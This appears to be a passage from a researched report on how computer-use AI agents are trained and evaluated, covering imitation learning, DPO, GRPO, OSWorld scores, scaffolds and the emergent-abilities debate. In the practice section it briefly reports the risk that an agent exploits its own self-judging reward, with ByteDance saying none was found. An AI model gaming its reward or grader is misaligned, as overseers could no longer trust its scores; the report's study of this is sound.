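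A recording shows what somebody clicked but not why. For the slide task, it might contain a click on the second-to-last thumbnail without the thought that both slides need copying and this one comes first. ByteDance first had a vision-language model write the missing thoughts after showing it the recorded action. These thoughts could be rationalisations, because a model that is shown the action can always write something that seems to lead to it. ByteDance therefore also had an early version of UI-TARS generate several thoughts and actions without seeing the recording, and kept the thoughts that led to the recorded action.

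For the successor, UI-TARS-2, the company returned to human annotators. Annotators in a pilot study could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking, so later annotators talked aloud while they worked, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025). Some were experts, and others were novices using unfamiliar programs, whose work captured the searching and wrong turns that a polished demonstration leaves out.

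Wrong turns matter because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a six-step task 83% of the time and a 15-step task only 63% of the time. Most recordings contain no mistakes, so they don't teach a model what to do after, for example, closing the wrong window. The model is therefore most likely to fail again after a mistake, when it is in a situation the recordings don't cover.

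ByteDance collected its model's own errors. Early agents ran tasks on hundreds of virtual PCs, and annotators marked the step where an attempt went wrong. They supplied the action the agent should have taken at that step, and the action it should take next if it had already made the mistake. For example, if the agent had closed a web page instead of bookmarking it, the next action was to reopen the page.

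Each correction gives a pair of actions for the same screen, one better than the other. ByteDance trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which has the loss

−ln σ( β · [ ln(π(good) / π_ref(good)) − ln(π(bad) / π_ref(bad)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The constant β controls how far the model can usefully drift from the copy. The model and the copy start out identical, so the loss starts at ln 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good action and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63. Ordinary imitation uses only the good action.

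Averaged over three runs, the largest UI-TARS model passed 18.8% of OSWorld's tasks within 15 steps before this stage and 22.7% after it, a gain of about 14 tasks. The smaller seven-billion-parameter model gained only one point, which could be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 14.9% under the same step limit a few months earlier.

The UI-TARS experiments also give a reason for keeping the thoughts. Reasoning before acting helped considerably on AndroidWorld, for which the model had no matching training data. On tests that resembled its training data, the model did slightly worse when it reasoned first and had only one try at each step, perhaps because it had effectively memorised the next click.

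### Practice with a score at the end

Imitation requires examples to copy, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. The simplest setup resembles an OSWorld test, with a script that gives a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, turns those payments into training signals by comparing several attempts at one task. If attempt i receives reward r_i, its advantage is

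A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose an agent tries the slide task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely.

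If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so software normally adds a tiny constant to it or skips the group to avoid dividing by zero. Either way, the model learns nothing from the task, even if one of the failed attempts came close.

Successes have the most influence when they are rare. When one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. When seven of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure has an advantage of −2.65.

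Developers start with imitation because an agent that never succeeds at a task has no successes to learn from in practice. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 57%. After imitation, the agent can still fail most of the time, but it has to succeed occasionally on enough tasks for practice to begin.

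The update also includes a brake. Let ρ be the probability that the updated model gives an action, divided by the probability it had when the agent made the attempt. GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. If ε is 0.2, a successful action that had a 10% probability earns credit for rising to 12% and none for rising further in that round. This stops a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much.

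A single score for a whole attempt doesn't show which steps were right. If an agent copies two slides correctly and puts them in the right order but forgets to save, training will discourage the correct steps along with the mistake. These errors should average out over enough attempts, because the correct steps also appear in successful ones, but long tasks require many attempts.

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares steps instead of attempts. Every properly formatted action that contributes to a success earns 1, every other action earns 0, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the steps in the group. If the two successes took 10 steps each and the six failures took 30 each, 20 of the 200 steps earn a reward. Each of those 20 steps gets an advantage of +3.0, and each step from a failure gets −0.33. Long failures therefore give the steps of a short success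 more weight.

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 with a different method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, a second network predicts the eventual reward from each point in an attempt, and a step gets credit when the result is better than predicted. In early trials, PPO produced higher and steadier rewards than GRPO. ByteDance first had to train the second network separately, because its initial predictions were often negatively correlated with the actual rewards.

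### What practice added to UI-TARS-2

ByteDance trained UI-TARS-2 to answer research questions by looking at web pages, use the functions of 690 websites, and play small browser games. It removed the obvious clues from the research questions.

The website tasks had no scripts to check them, so UI-TARS-2 judged its own attempts from the text of each attempt and the last five screenshots. On 300 human-labelled attempts, it had an F1 score of 83.8 as a judge. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that were real with the share of real successes that the judge recognised. The judge accepted a fairly high number of failed attempts. ByteDance suggests this did little harm because a failed attempt still contains many good steps, and says a manual inspection found no substantial sign of the agent exploiting its judge.

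Most of this practice took place in a browser, but scores rose on other devices too.

| Test | Before the final reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 64.6% | 73.3% |

The desktop gain amounts to about 16 tasks and the phone gain to about ten, so neither is conclusive alone. They are more persuasive because both scores rose and because UI-TARS-2 was barely ahead of UI-TARS-1.5 without the final reinforcement learning. UI-TARS-1.5 had scored 42.5% on the desktop and 64.2% on the phone, and nearly all of UI-TARS-2's improvement over it on those two tests came with that last stage. OSWorld's maintainers later measured UI-TARS-2 at 53.1% with 100 steps, but the table reports a different test.

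During training, the agent also came to write less reasoning before each action and take fewer steps on the website tasks. In mathematical reasoning models, by contrast, reasoning often gets longer as the model improves. ByteDance's explanation is that a computer responds to the agent's actions, so once the agent can predict the right click, it gains little by deliberating.

### Two systems, measured stage by stage

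Lai and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, measured a 14-billion-parameter model on OSWorld after every stage of training.

| Stage | OSWorld score |
|---|---|
| Untrained for the task | 15.2% |
| Imitation | 31.9% |
| First round of reinforcement learning | 42.0% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 41.5% |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8% |

Imitation added 16.7 points, and the two rounds of practice added about 14 more. The recordings used for imitation came mostly from other companies' proprietary models. On tasks where those models sometimes failed, the team trained its own model on the successful attempts and used it to produce more. On tasks where they always failed, the team picked a model at random from a pool for each action, and some of these mixed attempts finished tasks that no single model could.

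The stage in the fourth row left the score about the same but made the model's behaviour more varied again. After a few hundred updates, the model's attempts had become too similar to learn from, so this stage retrained it on a varied set of its earlier successes. In a separate comparison, a second round of practice without this stage earned lower rewards. ByteDance saw less of this loss of variety with UI-TARS-2, whose choices in interface tasks often became more varied during training.

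These results only partly reflect skill at using a graphical interface, because the agents could call ready-made commands for each program as well as click. The system's final version comes in two forms. The one built on a model that reads images scored 48.9%, and the one built on a text-only model scored 48.1%, even though practice can't have taught the text-only model to read screenshots.

Meituan's EvoCUA takes actions only through the mouse and keyboard. Xue and colleagues report the points that each stage added to two starting models.

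| Stage | Qwen3-VL-32B | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| More complete set of mouse and keyboard actions | +4.8 | – |
| Imitation of about 1,000 trajectories | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Imitation of its own successes | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| DPO on its errors | +3.2 | +3.0 |
| Second round of the previous two stages | +1.9 | +1.8 |

The largest single gain came from correcting how the action set described the keyboard. Qwen's original action set had no way to hold Shift while clicking, so the agent couldn't select several items at once, which made some spreadsheet tasks effectively impossible. OpenCUA's action set already allowed this. Part of an apparent training gain can therefore come from removing an arbitrary limit on the agent's actions.

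The other stages each added two to four points. These gains might differ if the stages ran in a different order, since a later stage has fewer easy failures left to fix. The results were consistent across two different starting models, which is more informative than any one figure.

In rejection sampling, a model tries a task repeatedly and then trains only on the attempts that passed. Even these attempts need editing. When Xue and colleagues left redundant steps in, the trained agent tended to click the same spot endlessly. They also had to balance the number of examples that ended with declaring success, because too many made the agent stop early and too few kept it from stopping at all.

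EvoCUA needed an enormous amount of practice to reach 56.7%, but its published training stages don't include reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO or PPO, which continually update the model from fresh attempts. EvoCUA tried that kind of training only in a preliminary experiment on another model. The exact algorithm may therefore matter less than having many reliably graded attempts, but this is a guess until someone compares both approaches using the same tasks and computation.

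### Tasks, checkers and machines

Practice on this scale needs far more tasks than people can write. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) provides 32,122 training tasks with automatic checkers. Each OSWorld task took people nearly five hours to write. At that pace, writing CUA-Gym's tasks would have taken about 157,000 hours, or about 80 working years.

Xue and colleagues have a model write each task and its checker together. The model receives a role, a skill and some files, such as a teacher, slide design and a half-finished presentation. It writes the instruction, a correct result and the code that checks for that result. The code runs in a virtual machine straight away, and any errors go back to the model to fix. Another agent then attempts the task. If the checker and a separate judging model often disagree about the agent's attempts, a person investigates. The team also removes tasks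 that resemble OSWorld's instructions, starting conditions or checkers too closely.

A model that writes both the solution and the checker can fit them too closely to each other. If it copies the slides with a particular command, it may check for a trace that only this command leaves, and an agent that used the menu would fail. CUA-Gym separates the two jobs with what Wang and colleagues call an information barrier, so the checker has to be based on the meaning of the task rather than the details of one solution.

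The other bottleneck is the number of virtual machines. UI-TARS-2 took about four seconds per step, so eight 30-step attempts at a task would occupy one machine for 16 minutes. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take one machine 111 days, or 2,000 machines about 80 minutes. ByteDance and Lai's group both ran several thousand virtual machines. Meituan says its platform can sustain more than 100,000 at once and start tens of thousands within a minute.

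At that scale, small faults are also repeated thousands of times. Xue and colleagues had to correct a keyboard setting that confused "<" with ">" and install extra fonts so that documents kept their proper layout. An agent that chose the right character but was penalised because the keyboard produced the wrong one would learn something false.

### Skills learned elsewhere

All these methods start with a model that already knows a great deal. In the results that Xue and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-VL-32B passed 5.9% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, and its successor Qwen3-VL-32B, in the version that reasons before answering, passed 41.0%. This 35-point gain is more than twice what all of EvoCUA's training added. Both Qwen models are general models of about the same size, but the newer one may well have had interface training of its own, so the figures don't show how much of the gain came from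 better reasoning.

The version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent built on GPT-4o scored 38.1% on the original OSWorld, and a later version built on o3, a reasoning model, scored 42.9%. Better reasoning probably helped, though OpenAI may have changed other things. Reasoning ability alone wasn't enough, since ByteDance's comparison lists the ordinary o3 as unable to do the desktop tasks at all.

ByteDance reports "substantial transfer" to agent tasks from reinforcement learning on general subjects but gives no figure. It tested a narrower kind of transfer by training two models to find information. One used only screen actions, while the other practiced sometimes with screen actions alone and sometimes with typed commands and tools added. The second model had half as much screen-only practice, yet it did better when both were limited to screen actions. Learning how to search apparently helped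 regardless of how the agent entered its requests. This makes it more plausible that training on programming problems improves clicking, though it is far from showing that it does.

### What the companies have disclosed

H Company's Holo3 is the hardest high scorer to explain. It averaged 80.4% in the official OSWorld-Verified results, far above any system with published stage-by-stage results. H Company says it built Holo3 from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a general model from the Chinese company Alibaba. H Company's *Open beta* adds that Holo3 trained on thousands of environments from the firm's "environment factory", in which coding agents build complete business web applications along with tasks and ways to check them.

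H Company says it trained an earlier model, Holo1.5, with large-scale imitation and then GRPO. Holo3 probably followed a similar path, but the company hasn't published how much each stage contributed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 80.4% came from the factory and how much from Qwen. H Company's *Introducing Holo4* says that Holo3 handles known interfaces well and that learning to operate new, custom ones is the next problem.

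The large American companies have described their methods only in outline. Anthropic says that it trained its first computer-use model on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that Claude quickly applied the skill elsewhere. If that is right, a strong general model needed surprisingly little interface practice to score 14.9% in October 2024. Anthropic's later models, which score above 80%, may have needed more.

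OpenAI said it trained its first agent partly with reinforcement learning, and Google described its October 2025 model as a specialised version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the three companies said in its announcement how many training tasks or virtual machines it used, or how the model scored before and after each stage of training.

Published work suggests that reinforcement learning may explain the fast gains of summer 2025, when scores for both Claude and ByteDance's general models rose more quickly than before. Lai's group described reinforcement learning across thousands of desktops in August 2025, and ByteDance did the same for UI-TARS-2 in September, so at least two teams had made the method work by then. The evidence that Anthropic used it is circumstantial. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike its predecessors, could still make progress late in a long attempt. Practice on complete attempts,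 including the mistakes, could produce that persistence, but so could a better base model.

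## How much comes from the software around the model and from longer runs?

A score can also rise when the main model stays the same. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 passed 23.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks when it ran alone with 100 steps, and 51.0% when a small second model, Jedi-7B, worked out where to click. That 28-point gain is slightly larger than the one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took seven months.

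### One missing skill

In the combined agent, o3 looks at the screenshot and describes the next action in words, and Jedi turns the description into coordinates. A task needs both good planning and accurate clicking, so if the two are independent, their success rates multiply. Suppose that o3 alone has a workable plan for 70% of the tasks and clicks accurately enough for a third of them. It then passes 23%. If Jedi clicks accurately enough for 73% of the tasks, the combined agent passes 51% with the same planning. These inputs are invented to fit the scores, but they show how poor clicking can keep an agent's score low even when it plans well.

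The scores by task type in *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) support this explanation, because the clicking model, Jedi, helped o3 on tasks where it had to click. Adding Jedi raised o3's score from 17% to 48% on office tasks and from 26% to 64% on browser, email and video tasks. On the 24 tasks that involve the operating system, many of which an agent can do by typing commands, o3 passed 15 alone and 12 with Jedi.

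Jedi helped much less when the planner was weak. With GPT-4o in place of o3, it reached only 29.3%. That was still a large improvement for GPT-4o, which had risen from 5% to 27% on the original OSWorld, according to *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*. But o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o when neither model had to find its own targets.

After that, more accurate clicking added little. GTA1, the clicking model trained with rewards for hits, comes in two sizes. The larger one finds 63.6% of the small targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, and the smaller one finds 50.1%. But with o3 as the planner, they passed 55.4% and 53.1% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points in both cases. *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* provides similar evidence. In its 2025 experiments, a clicking model less than half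 Jedi's size, paired with o3, beat Jedi in three of five task categories.

GTA1's 53.1% is harder to compare with o3 alone than Jedi's 51.0%. Yutori's copy of the leaderboard marks GTA1 as able to run code and Jedi as unable to. GTA1 also has o3 propose several actions at each step and then choose one. On the original OSWorld, Savarese and colleagues found that choosing from eight proposals instead of taking the first raised the score from 43.4% to 45.2%. That gain alone could account for GTA1's two-point lead over Jedi. The comparison between Jedi and o3 alone is imperfect too, because Jedi's instructions tell o3 to describe its target instead of giving coordinates.

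The o3 version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which gave the main model extra training, scored 42.9% on the original OSWorld with up to 200 steps. GTA1, which instead paired o3 with a separate clicking model, scored almost the same with 100 steps and one proposal per step.

### What agents do with more steps

The official results include several agents at three step budgets.

| Agent | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
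|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 29.7% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.5% | 27.3% | 27.4% |
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |

Some of the gain between 15 and 50 steps comes from OSWorld tasks that need more than 15 actions even if the agent makes no mistakes. Agents also rarely take the shortest route, so they can run out of steps on shorter tasks too.

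Most agents gain almost nothing beyond 50 steps. An agent stuck in a loop at step 50 is usually still stuck at step 100. Sonnet 4.5 and o3 used on its own are exceptions, perhaps in o3's case because it planned well enough to keep retrying its missed clicks. Kimi-VL, a much weaker model, scored 9.7% with 15 steps and 10.3% with 100.

This makes it hard to divide the gains between better models and longer runs. Sonnet 4 with 15 steps scored 31.2%, and Sonnet 4.5 with 100 steps scored 62.9%, a difference of about 32 points. Switching to Sonnet 4.5 first adds 12 points, and the extra steps then add 20. Adding the steps first gains only 10 points, and switching models then adds about 21. Roughly 10 points therefore depend on having both the better model and the longer run.

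The amount of work in a step can also vary. A scaffold called GBOX Agent scored 64.2% within 15 steps, more than Sonnet 4.5 scored with 100 steps. It may be unusually efficient, or it may count several actions as one step.

### Ten attempts, one answer

An agent that fails a task once may pass it on the next try. Simular's Agent S3, running GPT-5, averaged 62.6% over ten runs. When it made ten attempts at each task and submitted one of them, it scored 69.9%.

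The agent can't see the checker's verdict, so it needs another way to choose among its attempts. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, a model compares the screenshots before and after every action in each attempt and notes what changed. The second screenshot is taken three seconds after the action so that slow pages can load. The notes from one attempt, together with its first and last screenshots, form a "behavior narrative". A judge model then reads all ten narratives and picks one, as in a multiple-choice question.

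Most of the gain comes from comparing the attempts side by side. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, a single attempt passed 49.8% of the tasks on average. Having a judge score each of the ten attempts separately and submitting the highest scorer raised the pass rate only to 50.4%. Comparing narratives of the attempts raised it to 60.2%, and comparing plain screenshots raised it to 56.0%.

With GPT-5, the choice mattered on 159 tasks, where some attempts passed and others failed. The judge picked a passing attempt on 78.4% of them. These figures imply that all ten attempts passed on about 128 of the other tasks and all ten failed on about 74. A random choice would have been right on about 62% of the 159 tasks, and a perfect judge would have raised the overall score to almost 80%. The judge therefore achieved a little under half of the possible gain over random choice.

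Simular's researchers argue that the judge is more accurate than this, because people who reviewed its apparent mistakes found many correct results that OSWorld's scripts had rejected. They put its accuracy on the 159 tasks at 92.8%. But reviewing only the apparent mistakes could not lower the figure, though some of the attempts that passed may have been wrong too.

The judge made some of its real mistakes by choosing attempts that showed more activity. In four cases, one part of the agent had changed a file with code, and another part did not detect the changes and overwrote them by clicking. The clicking produced a long, detailed narrative, which the judge chose over the short record of an attempt that had finished the job in code.

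Using more kinds of model helps only if the judge can pick out the successful attempts. With four attempts per task, a mixture of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.6%. When four different models made one attempt each, 80.5% of tasks had at least one successful attempt, slightly more than with the two-model mixture, but the score fell to 68.4%.

One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 on average, so ten attempts and the judging cost more than $7 per task for a gain of seven points. The method also needs ten identical computers, and the attempts can't have permanent effects. It wouldn't work for sending an email, for example, because each attempt would send its own version before the best one was chosen.

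### Code, and who decides when to use it

CoACT-1 divides the work among three OpenAI models. o3 plans and assigns subtasks, o4-mini writes and runs scripts, and the model behind OpenAI's first computer-use agent does the clicking. The model assigned a subtask works on it in several rounds, then returns a summary to o3.

Song and colleagues tested what each kind of action contributed. The system passed 35.7% of the tasks with code alone, 50.7% with clicks alone, and 60.8% with both. Most of the ten points that code added came from office programs, where the score rose from 43.5% to 64.8%. With code alone, the system passed only 16% of browser, email and video tasks.

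Code accounts for the smaller part of CoACT-1's advantage. The clicking model scores about 31% by itself, and the clicks-only version of CoACT-1 scored almost 20 points more, presumably because o3 was still planning. When Song and colleagues replaced o3 with o4-mini as the planner and changed nothing else, the full system fell from 60.8% to 43.4%, which is lower than the clicks-only version scored with o3.

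Simular's own scaffold is a better test because the model was GPT-5 throughout. Agent S2, the predecessor of Agent S3, had one layer that set subgoals and another that carried them out, and it scored 48.8%. Removing the upper layer raised the score to 57.9%, and adding code raised it to 62.6%. Removing the layer added more than code did, and more than the ten attempts did later. The researchers explain that recent models can keep track of a short plan without a separate planner, which may keep subgoals that no longer make sense.

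Researchers are still looking for a better mix. *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) proposes a single interface for working with code, descriptions of the screen and images. The benefit of mixing may depend on the tasks, since CoACT-1 lost its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on user requests in Computer Agent Arena.

### A repair worth 17 tasks

Small changes to a scaffold can look like progress in the model. Claude Opus 4.7 first scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified. Vellum, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, later listed it at 82.8% and attributed the change to a higher token limit and a bug fix in the zoom tool, which enlarges part of the screen for the model. This account is second-hand and doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

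If the corrected score is right, the repairs raised the predecessor's score by about 17 tasks. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%, which is more than five points above its predecessor's original score but only 0.6 points, or about two tasks, above the corrected one.

Scaffolds can matter far more on other tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that doesn't involve ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a neutral scaffold and 99.9% with one tailored to OpenAI's models, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

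### The price in time

Most of these methods make the agent slower. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) timed Agent S2 on 37 OSWorld tasks with GPT-4.1 as its main model. Planning the next action and reflecting on the last one took between 75% and 94% of the time, depending on the program. Finding the place to click took 3% to 6%, and carrying out the actions took 1% or 2%. Most programs contributed only two or three tasks, so the differences between them mean little, but planning and reflection took most of the time in every program.

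Doubling an agent's step budget can more than double the running time. Late steps can take three times as long as early ones because the agent sends the model a growing history each time. If the time per step rises steadily from one minute to three over 50 steps, the second 25 steps take about two-thirds longer than the first 25.

Abhyankar and colleagues describe an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds. They also wrote an efficient route for every OSWorld task and compared these routes with records of 16 agents' runs. The best agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as they needed. One agent passed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure, which takes efficiency into account.

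More information can also slow an agent down. Producing an accessibility tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and sending it to the model added thousands of tokens to every step. In one word-processing task, the agent took 21 steps with screenshots alone but used all 50 allowed steps when it also had the tree.

Simpler scaffolds have since reduced some of this time. Agent S2 with GPT-5 took 39 minutes per task on average, and Agent S3 took 15. Choosing among ten attempts adds about 11 minutes on average, even if all the attempts run at once.

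### Has the scaffold's lead shrunk?

Official results from four dates show how far the best scaffold was ahead of the best single model without a coding tool.

| Date | Best single model | Best scaffold | Lead in points | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 43.9% | CoACT-1, 60.8% | 16.9 | 30% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3, ten attempts, 69.9% | 7.0 | 19% |
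| May 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | Pointer Agent, 83.6% | 3.2 | 16% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% | 4.2 | 30% |

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the best scaffold's lead over the best single model shrank by three-quarters in percentage points. But both failed far less often by the end of that period, and the scaffold had 30% fewer failures than the model at both dates. In log-odds, the lead fell by about 40%, from 0.68 to 0.40. The leaderboard doesn't name the model inside Intelligence-Indeed Agent, so part of its lead could come from a better model.

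Comparing the same model with and without a scaffold shows more clearly that scaffolds now add less. In 2025, Agent S2.5, another version of Simular's scaffold, raised o3 from 23.0% to 56.0% without using code. In 2026, Pointer Agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.1% to 81.5%, although The Decoder reports 78.4% for the bare model, which would shrink the gain to about three points. With Opus 4.7, Pointer Agent scored 83.6%, less than one point above the model's own corrected score. The OpenAPA scaffold raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76.2% to 78.3%. o3 is an extreme starting point because it hadn't learned to operate interfaces, which is largely why scaffolds helped it so much.

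Newer models now do much of the clicking and short-term planning that scaffolds once handled, but they haven't made a coding tool redundant. Every scaffold with an official score above the human testers' 72.36% can run code. The best scaffold that can't, UiPath's Screen Agent, scored 67.1% with Opus 4.5, while VLAA-GUI, which can run code, scored 76.3% with the same model. The two scaffolds differ in other ways, so code may not explain the whole nine-point gap.

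On tasks that take hours, there is more left for a scaffold to do, as StateAct's gain with Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 suggests.

Most of the rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.6% to Claude Fable 5's 86.0% must have come from the models themselves, because both had 100 steps, one attempt per task and no coding tool.

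## Can a score jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly?

OSWorld gives no credit for a task that is almost right. An agent that copies two slides but leaves them in the wrong order scores zero, the same as one that never finds the menu. With this scoring, an agent could get steadily better at each step for a year while its score barely moved. The score could then rise sharply once the agent started getting all the steps right in the same attempt. Researchers had debated the same possibility in language models before OSWorld existed.

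### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if "it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict such an ability.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plotted the scores of several model families against the computation used in training. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of computation. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA family. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

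On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters, without the redesign they had suggested. But size isn't the only factor. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than guessing on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice as big had not, perhaps because it had better training data.

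Wei and colleagues recognized that all-or-nothing marking could hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, they also measured the probability that models gave to the right answer, and it was already rising in small models whose scores were near chance. But they thought all-or-nothing marking explained only part of the pattern, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice questions, which have no half-right answers.

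A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo) argued that the choice of metric creates most of the jumps. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25, while the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. If the model's average loss per digit is "loss", its accuracy on an answer of L digits is about e^(−L × loss), so a smooth fall in loss can produce a steep rise in accuracy.

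"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric produces such jumps, using the GPT-3 family on four-digit addition and two-digit multiplication. Scoring the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them turned the jumps into gradual improvement. Adding more test questions showed that the small models did get some sums right, though too rarely for a shorter test to detect. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as expected when every digit must be correct.

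More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the reference answer, and the other checks whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the true outcome. The jumps disappeared, which weakens Wei and colleagues' argument from multiple-choice tests.

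Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the digits of a sum aren't really independent. Their argument also doesn't make the jumps less important in practice, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. For someone relying on the answer, going from 8% to 77% is a large change, even if nothing sudden happened inside the model.

### Jumps that survived a smoother metric

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the idea of emergence. The best evidence for their view is that researchers who also used continuous metrics still found abrupt changes.

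Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared their scores on 12 tests with their pre-training loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and maths problems in each language), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers repeated the analysis for MMLU and the Chinese exams with the Brier score and the probability of the right option, and found the same threshold.

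After that point the scores climbed gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. A forecast based on the flat part would miss the bend, but a developer who tested the model regularly during training would see the ability grow from a low level. Du and colleagues held the data and architecture fixed, so we can infer little from their threshold of 2.2 about models trained differently.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained to recall sequences. Each ability appeared at about the same loss in nearly all the models, though larger models reached that loss after fewer training examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous changes inside small models, using measurements that don't depend on a pass mark.

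Luck can also produce a jump. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. They repeated the training hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't.

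The share of training runs that succeeded rose gradually as the models got bigger. But a developer who trained one model of each size would see the score stay low while the runs happened to fail, then shoot up at the first success. The split between successful and failed runs remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with the loss on each answer's worst token. They did find one sudden change that wasn't due to luck. Single-layer models never learned to add the longer numbers, but the smallest models that could learn this were well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

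Zhao and colleagues then tried a real language model, Qwen2.5, with half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer 80 times, each time retraining it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most runs scored almost zero because the model couldn't produce a valid answer. At 10%, some runs still failed this way, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, the model learned the answer format in every run. A version of Qwen three times as large learned it reliably from the 10% mixture.

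These experiments are very different from operating a desktop. But they show that a single training run is a poor guide to what a model of a given size can learn, and that some of the difference between two releases could be luck.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, argues that an ability is emergent because it belongs to the network as a whole and nobody can derive it from what the individual neurons do. He considers both the metric and the loss threshold irrelevant. An ability could be emergent in this sense and still improve smoothly, so his argument doesn't help explain a jump in a score.

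### Thirty steps in a row

The argument about sums applies directly to agents. If a task takes n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the agent completes the task with probability

P = p^n

Agents average about 30 steps on the original OSWorld tasks. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions when it sent them one at a time.

| Success per step | Success over 30 steps | Success over 318 steps |
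|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | below 0.1% |
| 98% | 55% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.75% | 93% | 45% |

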